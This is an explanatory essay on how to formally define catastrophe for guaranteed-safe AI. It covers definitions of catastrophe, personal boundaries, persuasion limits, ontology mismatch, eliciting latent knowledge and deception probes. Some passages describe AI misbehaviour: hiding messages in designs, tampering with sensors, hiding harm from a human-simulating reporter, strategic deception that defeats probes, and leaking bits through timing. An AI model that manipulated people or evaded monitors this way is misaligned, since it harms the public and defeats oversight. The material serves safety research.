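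This definition also has the problem of the two systems at the hospital. If there is a 30% chance that somebody else's AI system will cause a disaster this year, a policy that prevents that disaster meets the limit even if it has a 30% chance of causing one itself. This is because the limit applies to the total probability of disaster, regardless of who causes it. Some people will accept that, but anyone who thinks a developer has a special duty not to cause a disaster will need an additional condition.

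"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. At the waterworks, it could mean that the pumps stop, that they follow a fixed schedule or that a human operator runs them. In a 2021 post, Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing an AI system with one that hands every decision to a human. Random actions would be a less reliable baseline, since they might have almost no effect in one environment and be disastrous in another.

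The baseline's date also matters. Once an AI system has run the economy for ten years, switching it off might kill millions, so a baseline set then would make almost any behaviour look acceptable. If engineers fix the baseline at deployment, the system cannot lower the standard by making people depend on it.

None of this determines how large ε should be. Ammann thinks the people affected should decide how much risk is acceptable, and wants the programme to develop ways for them to deliberate and to combine their preferences through quantitative bargaining.

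### Catastrophic performance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare outcomes by their value to the person who designs an AI agent. A reward function r gives the value of each state to the designer. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later states. The value of a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …

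Their **baseline value**, V∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below it is detrimental, but that includes a robot knocking over a vase, so they need a second point to measure how bad an outcome is.

They rejected the worst possible value because it is what a malicious agent would achieve. The more common worry about AI is that an agent pursues some other goal and destroys what people value as a by-product, much as people who clear a rainforest do not set out to torture its animals. They define an **orthogonal value**, V⊥, as the expected value of a random trajectory that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, the trajectory is statistically independent of r, and its distribution is the one with the shortest computer program among all that meet this condition.

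An agent's expected performance V is **η-catastrophic**, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At η = 0, performance is no better than the baseline, and at η = 1, the baseline's entire advantage over an arbitrary trajectory is lost. The definition makes sense only if V∅ is higher than V⊥. According to the paper, this should hold in realistic cases because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings.

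Its worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps round at the edges. The state of the world is one square. The reward is high near a good square, low near a bad one and close to zero elsewhere. Before the designer specifies any preferences, each square is equally likely to be the good one or the bad one, so a trajectory unrelated to those preferences has an expected reward of zero, which makes the orthogonal value 0.

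The baseline is better because past human work has brought the world close to the good square and because, without the agent, people move it one step closer with a probability of 80% at each time step. With γ = 0.9, the starting position contributes about 4.1 and later progress about 3.7, so V∅ is about 7.8. An agent that reduces the expected value to 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that keeps the world where it started reduces the value to 4.1 and is 0.47-catastrophic. This second agent destroys nothing, but ending human progress counts under the definition as nearly half of a complete loss.

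Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would regard a move across a grid as a catastrophe, so they also discuss the building game Minecraft. Suppose people have spent years building a city in a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A Python expression of only 12 symbols gives every arrangement of blocks the same probability. A world chosen this way would almost certainly contain no city, and would be very unlikely to contain the city the designer most hates, in which every building looks like a giant spider. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no equally short program could describe a good city, but concede that one could if someone invented a programming language for the purpose.

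A more serious limitation for ruling out catastrophe is that V is an average. Suppose that V∅ is 100 and V⊥ is 0. A method of building agents that gives 110 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0 in the other averages 108.9, which is above V∅. By this definition the method is not catastrophic to any degree, although it has a 1% chance of destroying everything. A specification would need a separate limit on the probability of very bad individual trajectories.

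Discounting can also make a slow disaster count for little. In the grid example, the rewards after the first 50 steps account for only about 0.5% of the total weight. An agent that left the rewards in those 50 steps unchanged and then permanently reduced the reward to zero would lower the value by about 0.05 out of 7.8, which is less than 0.01-catastrophic. A discount factor closer to 1 would give the later loss more weight, so choosing the factor is partly a moral decision about the future.

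### Why permanence is not a safety property

Permanent disempowerment is one of the outcomes that a definition of existential catastrophe is supposed to cover. Suppose that somebody has defined a predicate I(t), which is true if people have real influence over their future at time t. Disempowerment is permanent if there is a time T after which I(t) is always false. The specification that forbids it is therefore:

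for every time T, there is a later time t at which I(t) is true.

In Alpern and Schneider's terms, this is a liveness property, not a safety property. After 500 years without any influence, people might regain it in year 501, so no finite record can prove that the loss is permanent. "Irreversible collapse" has the same problem.

A verifier can sometimes prove a liveness property within a world model, and supermartingale certificates now exist for such properties. But a monitor could never observe a violation, and the property does not apply to the short, finite trajectories in Dalrymple's plan. It is also too weak, because one day of human influence per century would satisfy it.

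It is easier to show that extinction is permanent than to show that a loss of human influence is. If a model's equations give a population of zero no way to recover, they imply that the loss is permanent as soon as no people are left. No comparable equation shows that people who have lost their influence can never regain it.

So in practice a specification needs a finite stand-in. The simplest is a deadline, such as "people are never without influence for more than 30 days". This is a safety property, but an AI system could satisfy it by handing back control for one day each month.

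A better stand-in would require that, at every step, people have some plan that would restore their influence within 30 days with a probability of at least 99% in the world model. Staying within the set of states where such a plan exists is a safety property. Engineers use the same idea when they require that a backup controller can still rescue a machine. This requirement catches a loss of control before it becomes permanent, but checking it takes a model of what people could do against an AI system that might be resisting them.

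### How much moral judgement each definition needs

The definitions differ in what people have to decide before a verifier can start.

| Definition | A hundred attacks with 50 deaths each | Slow loss of control without deaths | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory count | Not a catastrophe if each attack is a separate incident | Not a catastrophe | Which losses and conduct count, and the thresholds |
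| Causal harm | Every victim is harmed | Depends on the utilities and the default | Utilities and a default for each person, and how to add up harms |
| Extra risk over doing nothing | Depends on H and on the risk without the system | Depends on whether H includes it | H, the meaning of "doing nothing" and the limit ε |
| Catastrophic performance | Depends on how much the designer values the lives | Counts if the designer values control and the loss comes early enough | The value of every state, the discount factor and η |

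The statutory count needs the fewest decisions, though some are contestable. A serious injury counts as much as a death, and the two thresholds equate one casualty with about $20 million of property. These choices are easier to see and argue about than choices inside a utility function.

At the other extreme, the definition of catastrophic performance requires the designer's complete preferences, which a coarse definition was supposed to make unnecessary. This matters less for the paper's theoretical analysis, since a theorem can hold for a whole class of preferences without anyone writing them down, but a verifier that has to approve a particular policy needs the actual preferences.

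The causal and do-nothing definitions are in between, but a limit on extra risk is only as coarse as its H. If H is "more than 50 people die", applying the limit takes little more moral judgement than applying the statute, but it still misses a loss of control in which nobody dies. Extending H to cover that loss means deciding how much influence people are entitled to. Dalrymple's preferred candidate, respect for the boundaries around people, is partly an attempt to decide this without assigning a value to every outcome.

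## Defining catastrophe as the violation of personal boundaries

Stabbing, poisoning and infecting people all involve something entering a person's body without permission. Dalrymple hoped to define catastrophe by this common feature. He proposed that a catastrophe is an event that crosses the boundaries of a great many people, and that a verifier could check for it without knowing what any of them want.

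In the written dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agrees with a summary of the plan as locating the important boundaries in the world and then protecting them. He mainly means the boundaries around people, and to some degree those around animals and plants. He also agrees that protecting these boundaries would provide much, but not all, of what "safety" ought to mean.

### Markov blankets

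A **Markov blanket** is a set of variables that screens the inside of a system off from its outside. For a person, the influences run roughly like this:

outside world → skin and senses → organs and brain → muscles and voice → outside world

No arrow runs straight from the outside world to the organs and brain. The temperature of a room, for example, affects the liver only by way of the skin and the lungs. Someone who already knew the present state of the body, the skin and the inhaled air could not predict the liver's temperature a moment later any better by reading the thermometer on the wall. In symbols, if X is the inside, B the blanket and E the environment,

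P(next X | X, B, E) = P(next X | X, B).

Real boundaries leak, so a specification needs a measure of how much gets through. Dalrymple credits the mathematics of boundaries to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who divides the blanket into a passive part, through which the world acts on the person, and an active part, through which the person acts on the world. Influence that reaches the inside without going through the passive part is a leak. In simplified form, its size at each step is

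leak = I(next X ; E | X, B),

where I is the conditional mutual information. This is the number of bits by which knowing E improves a prediction of the next X, for someone who already knows X and B.

Suppose a virus is in the air half the time, and the variables in B do not record it. If the body always keeps it out, the leak is zero. If the virus always gets in when present, the leak is one bit, and if it gets in one time in ten, the leak is about 0.05 bits. The leak measures influence rather than harm, so a splinter that always gets in would have a leak about 20 times as large as that of a deadly virus that gets in one time in ten.

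The result also depends on which variables the modeller puts in B. Physical influences travel through space, so over short enough time steps, a complete description of a thin layer around the body would screen off the outside perfectly. That description would include any knife passing through the layer, so a stabbing would leak zero bits. To register the stabbing, B has to describe the normal working of skin and senses and leave the knife out. With long time steps, ordinary sight looks like a leak, because light from a lamp can reach the eye and change the brain within a single step.

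Dalrymple accepts that the formalism's notion of time, a single clock for the whole world, is "clearly inadequate". He would prefer to record only which events causally precede which others. According to him, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant wants to define boundaries without assuming time at all, which Dalrymple considers better still but even harder to work out.

### Why it might need little ethics

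A rule against violating people's bodily boundaries applies equally to a monk and a stockbroker, without anyone having to decide which of them lives better. In January 2023 Dalrymple described defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings as his favourite target for a powerful AI system, and called it far less ambitious than "human values".

His proposal still draws on ethics. In the dialogue he borrows three kinds of wrong from the philosopher Garrett Cullity: doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and excluding people from cooperation. He hopes to use boundaries to formalise a prohibition on each. The third prohibition is the most ambitious. An AI system that can predict people in detail might treat them like scripted characters in a video game. Boundaries could pick out the people in its world model, so that engineers can require the system to treat them as players with choices of their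 own. His interviewer points out that a person's inside would no longer be hidden from a system that had a detailed enough brain scan and the means to simulate it. For such a system "the boundaries abstraction falls apart", and a superintelligent system is the most likely to have both the scan and the means to simulate it.

Dalrymple also sketched a score for a "night watchman", an AI system that would guarantee everyone's basic security and do nothing else. If vᵢ is how badly person i's boundary has been violated, and sᵢ is how far that person falls short of a baseline share of natural resources, the score can be written as

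the minimum, over all people i, of −vᵢ and −sᵢ.

The score depends only on the worst-off person, so benefits to others cannot offset a violation of one person's boundaries. But the score is the same whether one person is murdered or everyone is, because the first murder already sets the minimum. A definition of catastrophe therefore also needs a count, such as "more than N people have vᵢ above c", and choosing N and c requires some of the moral judgement that boundaries were supposed to avoid.

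### Testing the definition on cases

The simplest version of the rule forbids anything outside a person's body from entering it. This rule classifies some catastrophes correctly but misclassifies several everyday cases.

| Case | What happens at the boundary | Does the simple rule forbid it? | Would most people forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | A weapon breaks the skin | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | A virus gets in | Yes | Yes |
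| Surgery with consent | A scalpel breaks the skin | Yes | No |
| Ordinary breathing in company | Other people's carbon dioxide gets in | Yes | No |
| Cutting off a city's water | Nothing gets in | No | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Words arrive through the eyes and ears | No | Yes |

Pandemics suit the definition best, because biologists can study the boundary itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a check that compares every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane would show whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. If none could, the virus would not infect anyone, and this could be established without simulating a human body. The check is conservative and would also reject some helpful gene therapies. To allow useful sequences, the paper proposes preparing antibodies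 against each threatening protein and refusing to synthesise only those for which no antibody works. The check still covers only viruses. The cholera bacterium, for example, stays in the gut and does its damage with a toxin, without entering human cells.

For air and water, the rule needs a limit on quantity. A commenter on the dialogue asks which toxins, and how much of them, a person may give someone before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath is acceptable. In the waterworks example, every glass of tap water puts some chlorine into a resident's body. The limit of 4 mg/L comes from evidence about health and a judgement about acceptable risk, and could not be derived from the idea of a boundary.

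Cutting off people's water harms them by withholding something, so nothing crosses a boundary. Dalrymple agrees that clean air, clean water and a few other things need separate conditions. People also depend on food, heating and hospitals, so it is unclear where the list would end. An AI system that took over the whole economy and then stopped maintaining it could starve humanity without crossing a personal boundary.

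### The cancer problem

Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's view that his plan could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which starts inside a person's boundary, because intervening there would conflict with preserving the boundary.

A conflict between curing cancer and preserving the boundary suggests that Q forbids the cure. If Q merely didn't require it, doctors could carry on as before. But if Q forbids it, then it is false that everything people would endorse on reflection implies Q. A future could honour every principle people would endorse and still violate Q because surgical robots remove tumours from patients who ask them to. Q would then no longer lie between the whole of human values and "don't kill everyone", where Dalrymple expected to find a natural property.

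The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis can still be true, because it does not depend on that implication, but his reason for optimism is weaker. Patients would also suffer. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so a ban on AI-assisted treatment that does little harm over a few weeks would do great harm over decades.

Another problem is deciding whose actions count. If Q forbids every boundary crossing in a trajectory, a human surgeon violates it by operating on a patient. If Q forbids only crossings that the AI system causes, the specification must define causation in the world model, including for cases where the system only advises the surgeon.

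### What a consent clause would need

Dalrymple uses surgery to explain why protecting boundaries is not enough. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but overly strict protection of boundaries would prevent the operation. He attributes to Critch a fuller idea, "boundary protocols", which would let people open their boundaries to one another safely. Dalrymple thinks these would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but he does not see how to work out the mathematics.

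The obvious repair is to count a crossing as a violation unless the person consented to it. Part of this is easy to formalise. The world model could contain a signed record that expires and that lapses if the patient withdraws consent. The record would name the procedure, so consent to removing a tumour would not cover removing a kidney. It is much harder to state in the model's terms that the patient understood the procedure and that nobody threatened or deceived them. The clause also needs a rule for people who cannot consent but whom nearly everyone would want doctors to treat, such as small children and patients who arrive at a hospital unconscious.

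With such a clause, Q would permit the robots that remove tumours on request, which fixes much of the problem with the chain. But if the signature is enough, an AI system could talk a billion people into signing up for a lethal implant, and Q would not count it as a violation. The clause protects people only if it excludes consent obtained by manipulation, so it depends on a definition of manipulation.

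Some disputes would remain even with perfect consent. The commenter who asked about toxins also asks when a fetus gets a boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one. For boundaries with no single natural location, such as those of property or a town, the commenter suggests following local law and custom. This would make the system easier to introduce, since it would enforce boundaries that people already recognise. But Q would then differ between countries and include any flaws in each country's law.

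### Persuasion

Words reach the brain through the eyes and ears, which belong to the passive part of the boundary. Given what a person sees and hears, the speaker has no further influence on the person's brain, so the leak is zero for both a geometry lesson and indoctrination by a cult. Counting all speech as a crossing would forbid the geometry lesson as well as the indoctrination.

One of the researcher Wei Dai's less familiar scenarios for an AI disaster is that "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." Memetic warfare means attacking people with ideas. In another version of the worry, AI systems supply such convincing arguments for any position that nobody can join a discussion without risking their values. Wei Dai thinks this catastrophe is among the hardest to specify formally. He calls it "values-complete or metaphilosophy-complete", meaning that specifying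 it seems to require either a full account of human values or a settled theory of good philosophical reasoning. He asks how anyone could otherwise check whether an argument is leading people to a conclusion that is wrong by their own values.

Another sceptic asked Dalrymple for a specification that would let someone's ideas change radically without letting that person be driven insane. The size of the change cannot be the test, because someone who leaves a cult may revise as many beliefs as someone who joins one. A ban on false statements would help, but a system could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to leave out.

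Dalrymple first replies that the superintelligent system is allowed to argue only that a policy meets the specification, not about what the specification should contain. This protects the people who review the proof, but it does not protect the public from the policy itself, which might include talking to them.

He relies on two features of the plan for that. The first is a penalty on how far the world departs from the status quo, the course of events in which no powerful AI system acts. By itself, this penalty would give the system a reason to control people so that they behave as predicted. The second feature, deep Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, is supposed to remove that reason. If the model cannot predict how people would react to interference, the surest way to limit the worst-case departure is to leave them alone.

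Wei Dai asked how Dalrymple would define this departure. Any useful plan has countless side effects on what people later think and do, and the specification has to permit those while forbidding propaganda. In the waterworks example, suppose contamination gets into the pipes and the AI system could send residents a notice to boil their water. If the model treats any reaction to any message as possible, the worst case after the notice is as bad as the worst case after an incitement to riot. Sending no notice then looks safest, and people fall ill. Narrowing the range of possible reactions would allow the system to send the notice, but someone would have to know enough psychology to justify the narrower range.

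Another commenter suggested scoring each plan as if certain variables, such as people's opinions, had stayed at their status quo values. A system would then gain nothing by changing opinions or holding them fixed. This approach requires engineers to know which variables to treat this way, and it would not prevent a plan from driving people mad as a side effect.

Dalrymple also concedes that someone could deliberately recreate the danger by replacing the uncertain model of people with a detailed model of how their nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy might produce persuasive arguments when deployed. He treats this as misuse, which governments would have to prevent by controlling access to computing power.

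His most defensible reply is to narrow the scope. He thinks that until AI is fully aligned with human values, very capable systems should influence people's minds only through the agreed goals they achieve in the world. A system might design a better solar panel, and cheap electricity might change how people think, but the system would not chat with them. He accepts that equally capable general-purpose chatbots would not be safe without full value alignment. The defence of guaranteed safe AI likewise treats natural language as too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

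The sceptic who had asked about insanity was not reassured. Under this rule, a malicious system "can only manipulate your mind indirectly", which falls short of a guarantee. It could, for example, hide a message in the details of an engineering design. Dalrymple proposed penalising complicated designs, and expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The sceptic replied that a simple design can still manipulate by omission, and that failing to find a danger in experiments does not guarantee that there is none.

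### A limit on bits

A specification could limit how much an AI system can communicate, instead of judging what its messages do to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* tried to reconstruct such a limit from the text, in reply to the sceptic who had asked for a sound model of human psychology. The model would assume that people are psychologically safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. People would use the system at most N times, and each use would reveal at most one bit, because the system could only give the single correct answer or decline to answer.

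This assumption is coarse in the intended sense, since it involves no theory of good arguments. With 20 bits, a system can choose among about a million possible messages, far fewer than a free conversation allows. The reader who proposed it also listed its weaknesses:

- Nobody knows a safe value of N, and it would vary with time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 in a year.
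- The system could leak extra information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.
- Researchers who inspect the system's internal workings might pick up messages from them.
- Drugs and disease also affect the mind, so the physical environment needs its own proof.

The budget of N bits would also have to cover all AI systems together, unless someone could prove that separate systems cannot coordinate. The number of bits does not measure how much a message matters, since one bit is enough to tell a patient whether a tumour is malignant, and the answer can change every plan the patient has.

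Wei Dai's argument is therefore strong against any specification that tries to separate good persuasion from bad, and weaker against one that prevents the system from talking. But preventing it from talking would rule out advice, teaching and most of what people now use AI for. A mistake about persuasion would also be unusually hard to correct, because Dalrymple's plan depends on people noticing gaps in the specification when the system shuts down, and people whom the system has manipulated may not notice any.

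### How far the formal work has got

In 2023 a commenter objected that the plan relied on unfinished mathematics and that no full mathematical description of boundaries was available. Dalrymple replied that this was "basically correct" and that the plan was more like a research agenda than an engineering project. Researchers then planned two workshops for early 2024, one on the concept of boundaries and one on the mathematics. According to the dialogue from that period, Critch had defined boundaries, but his definition depended on the single clock, and nobody had formalised the protocols that consent requires.

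In 2025, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as a demonstration. It would protect a boundary that engineers draw around a computer network, which is far easier to locate than the boundary of a person. The sceptic who asked about insanity also asked whether anyone was working on toy examples, and suggested starting with mental influence. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that a policy respects personal boundaries, even in a toy world.

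## When the model's terms do not match what people meant

A verifier might prove that "nobody is killed" holds on almost every trajectory in a world model, and people could still die. The proof is about a variable in the model labeled "alive". It protects people only if that variable matches who is actually alive, or at least errs on the safe side. Premise 4 of the argument for a coarse Q is that its terms refer to the right things in the world. When they don't, there is an **ontology mismatch**, which can arise in several places.

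### From the meter to the water, and from atoms to people

A predicate may describe a sensor's reading when people care about the state the sensor measures. Suppose a chlorine meter reads 2 mg/L while the water is at 6. A predicate that requires the reading to stay within the limit of 4 is satisfied, although residents are drinking water well above that limit. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by writing the predicate about the water itself and modelling the meter's possible faults, including tampering. Dalrymple (davidad) relies on this approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His verifier checks a policy against the whole modelled world, so a policy that tampers with a sensor should fail the check, but only if the model includes that kind of tampering.

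The gap is wider when a concept has no definition in physical terms. Chlorine concentration can be defined in molecules per litre, but nobody has a physical definition of "person" or "alive". Even if a model tracked every atom on Earth without error, someone would still have to specify which arrangements of atoms are living people.

How hard it is to translate people's terms into the model's depends on how the model describes the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, give an easy case. People think of a diamond as "in the vault" or "out of the country", while an AI's model records what is at each point in space. A short program can translate by searching those points for the diamond. It would be much harder to find individual people in a model that predicts how societies develop using principles that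 never mention anyone's beliefs or wishes. The team worries most about learned models whose internal workings do not match any concept people would recognise, and large language models already look partly like this.

The terms can also go out of date. An old model of the waterworks might have a single number for chlorine, while a better one separates free chlorine from chlorine that has combined with ammonia. A sample with 3 mg/L of free chlorine and 2 mg/L of combined chlorine is above "4 mg/L of chlorine" if the predicate refers to the total, but not if it refers only to free chlorine. Somebody has to decide which was meant before the old predicate can be applied to the new model.

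### Carrying a predicate over to a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls it an **ontological crisis** when an agent whose goal is defined in one model's terms adopts a better model in which those terms may not exist. In his example, an agent with a classical physics model has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the model defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the old definition no longer determines which states meet the goal.

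The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its sensor readings, because every model has to predict those. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about changes in the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

He proposes to translate the goal automatically. For models with a finite number of states, he looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then values a new state by averaging over the old states it might correspond to. To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ in the opposite direction and requires each model to imitate the other. For every action x,

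T₁ˣ ≈ ψT₀ˣφ,

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the effect of x in the old and new models. Reading from right to left, one translates a new state into old terms, takes the action there and translates the result back. The same has to work with the models swapped, and the two must predict similar sensor readings. A program adds up the errors and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten searches gave this translation:

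| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

Translation can turn a safety predicate that was true or false into a matter of degree. Suppose the old predicate forbade location 3. After translation, new location 4 is forbidden, and new location 3 is forbidden with a probability of about one half. A cautious engineer would forbid both, which might rule out one harmless location.

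De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A limitation that matters more for Q is that the map φ depends only on how states behave and what the sensors show. If two states of the new model behave alike and look alike, the method cannot distinguish them, even if one contains a person and the other a convincing imitation.

### The disassembled people

A commenter on Dalrymple's plan offered a case in which this distinction determines whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe. An AI system predicts a future in which self-replicating nanobots have taken the whole world apart, built computers, and recorded in detail how the world used to be. The recordings are now part of some complicated computation.

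If "alive" requires a body with working organs, everyone is dead, but if a faithful enough simulation of a person counts as that person, everyone may be alive. Their well-being would then depend on what happens to them in the computation. Better sensors or physics would not settle this, because people could agree on the position of every atom and still disagree about whether anyone is alive. The commenter thinks that banning all such futures would give up much of what the future could contain, and that allowing them would let in many kinds of catastrophe.

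The ban does much less harm if it is temporary. People who want to upload their minds can wait, as the commenter accepts, and Dalrymple intends his conditions to apply only until people find something better. But a hostile AI system could also wait, so the commenter adds that the protective system would have to stop every other powerful AI system that human experts had not approved, perhaps by cryptographic signature. The commenter thinks this might be possible.

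### Fewer terms with more weight on each

A coarse Q has fewer terms to connect to the world. If each term independently has a 1% chance of a faulty definition, a specification with three terms has about a 3% chance of containing at least one fault, and one with a hundred terms has a 63% chance.

But a long specification is partly protected against its own mistakes, because a policy must meet all its conditions at once. Suppose the definition of "alive" mistakenly includes people in a permanent coma. If Q requires only that everyone stays alive, a policy that puts a whole city into a coma satisfies it. A longer specification might also require that schools open, households draw water and patients keep their appointments. Those conditions would rule out the coma, even though nobody wrote them to define life. A coarse Q is less likely to contain a faulty definition, but a fault in it does more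 damage.

### Writing the links down

Dalrymple wants people to understand and approve the links between levels of description. One commenter summarises the plan as a "herculean effort" to build a model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. AI systems would draft most of it, and people would review it much as programmers review code. Dalrymple points out that Google's codebase has several billion lines and that, by his account, at least three people have reviewed every one. Some of the AI systems would search for trajectories that the current model allows but would astonish a human expert, since these often reveal a bad link.

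For "nobody is killed", the links have to define who counts as a person and who counts as alive. A cautious specification defines "person" widely enough to include newborn babies and unconscious patients, and "alive" narrowly enough that a system cannot keep someone "alive" in a form most people would call dead. Q then forbids the nanobots' future because a recording does not meet the narrow definition. This does not settle the philosophical question of whether a recorded person survives.

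The narrow definition would then forbid some operations. Surgeons sometimes stop a patient's heart to operate, which would break a rule that requires a heartbeat at every moment. An exception for hearts that restart within a few hours fixes this, but people have to audit every exception. The links must also extend down to whatever level the AI system can act on. If a system can design proteins, a definition in terms of heartbeats is useful only with a model that connects proteins to hearts. That model can be inexact as long as it is a sound abstraction.

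The links also have to change as science advances. Dalrymple's plan stores people's preferences separately from the causal model, and they must be "rebased" when the model changes. Programmers use the word for reapplying their own edits on top of somebody else's new version. Here people would check the rebased preferences, whereas de Blanc's method translates automatically. Dalrymple doubts there are many cases where an AI system could deduce from existing data that the model's physics is wrong and exploit the error.

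He finds it much more plausible that people can fully understand a predictive world model than that they can extract what a trained policy knows. If nobody understands some parts of a learned model, he would discard them and use the rest. But those parts may predict something important, in which case the remaining model has to allow for many more possibilities to stay sound. Christiano and colleagues think the right correspondence between an unfamiliar model and everyday concepts might "click into place" once somebody found it. But they were not satisfied with that hope, because they wanted a procedure for recognising the right correspondence for any model people might face.

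### Training a network to recognise the concept

If nobody can write a definition of "alive", a neural network might learn one from examples, as in Level 4 of the ranking of specifications. Christiano and colleagues explain why this is difficult with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system runs the defences that protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. The video might look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan would leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera.

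To predict what the video will show after tampering, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. So the team considers adding a second component, the **reporter**, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer. **Eliciting latent knowledge**, or ELK, is the problem of getting the reporter to report what the predictor represents, including facts that people cannot see.

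Two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

- The **direct translator** finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the world and reports where it is.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers when people can see what happened, so they have the same training loss and training does not favour the translator. If people sometimes label an example wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake. The two also give different answers when a plan is good enough to fool people. If the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is still there.

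Such a mismatch turns a coarse Q into a different predicate. If Q uses a human simulator to define death, "nobody is killed" becomes "nobody who watched the available video would believe that anyone had been killed", which a policy could satisfy by killing people and hiding the bodies.

Christiano and colleagues tried to find a penalty that would rule out the simulator. A penalty on complexity may not work, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. If the predictor describes the world atom by atom, translating from atoms to diamonds may be even more complex. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although they thought a cleverly designed dataset might fix it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for ideas, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator distinguishes between worlds that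 look the same on camera. But a bad reporter could get the reward by varying its answers at random.

In 2021 the team hoped to make significant progress within a year. The Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still uses the example of a diamond monitored by cameras. It aims to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that tampering will make the diamond appear to stay.

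*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true. The paper uses the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly.

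Given the theorem, we can either accept less than certainty or look inside the model. Experiments with **probes**, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, are fairly encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes still recovered the right answers, even on problems harder than those they were trained on.

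Later results are more mixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews them using AUROC, a score where 1 means a probe separates truth from falsehood perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. But in one study of four models, the average score fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training never targeted the probe.

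A score far below 0.5 is a strange failure, because reversing the probe's answers would make most of them right. In the paper's own tests, probes trained only on a model's honest answers scored near zero once the model began to deceive, while probes trained on a mix of honest and deceptive answers scored 1.000. The likely reason is that "this is true" and "the model will output this" always coincide in honest answers, so a probe can learn to detect the second instead of the first. This closely resembles the problem of the two reporters. Training on both kinds of answer fixes it if people know which answers in the training set are false.

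For catastrophe, people would need labeled examples for questions like whether the recorded people are alive, and nobody can provide those labels. A probe can show that a model represents something as true, but that helps only if the model's concept matches what people meant.

### Keeping several readings of "harm"

People could also describe the harmful event in ordinary language and let an AI system stay uncertain about what the words mean. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how a system with such uncertainty can still bound the probability of harm. Their system considers many theories of how the world works and when harm occurs. Each theory starts with a prior weight and gains weight when it predicts the data well.

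The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote is dangerous if it overrules the member who is right. Following the most pessimistic member is safe but may forbid nearly everything. The team therefore ignores members whose theories have become implausible and follows the most pessimistic of the rest.

Suppose the waterworks controller wants to change the dosing in one district, and three theories remain.

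| Theory | Weight after seeing the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 30% |

The weighted average risk is about 0.8%. A more cautious bound considers only theories whose weight is at least a fraction k of the combined weight of that theory and those above it in the list. With k = 0.05, B stays because 8 is about 8% of 98, but C is dropped because it has only 2% of the total, so the bound is 1%. With k = 0.01, all three stay and the bound is 30%.

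If k is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the procedure never discards that theory, so the bound is never below the true risk. If the three theories began with equal weights, a 95% guarantee needs k below about 0.017, so the relevant bound is 30%. The 1% bound is guaranteed with a probability of only about 85%. With a million equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee would need k below one in 20 million, and the procedure might then keep many absurd theories.

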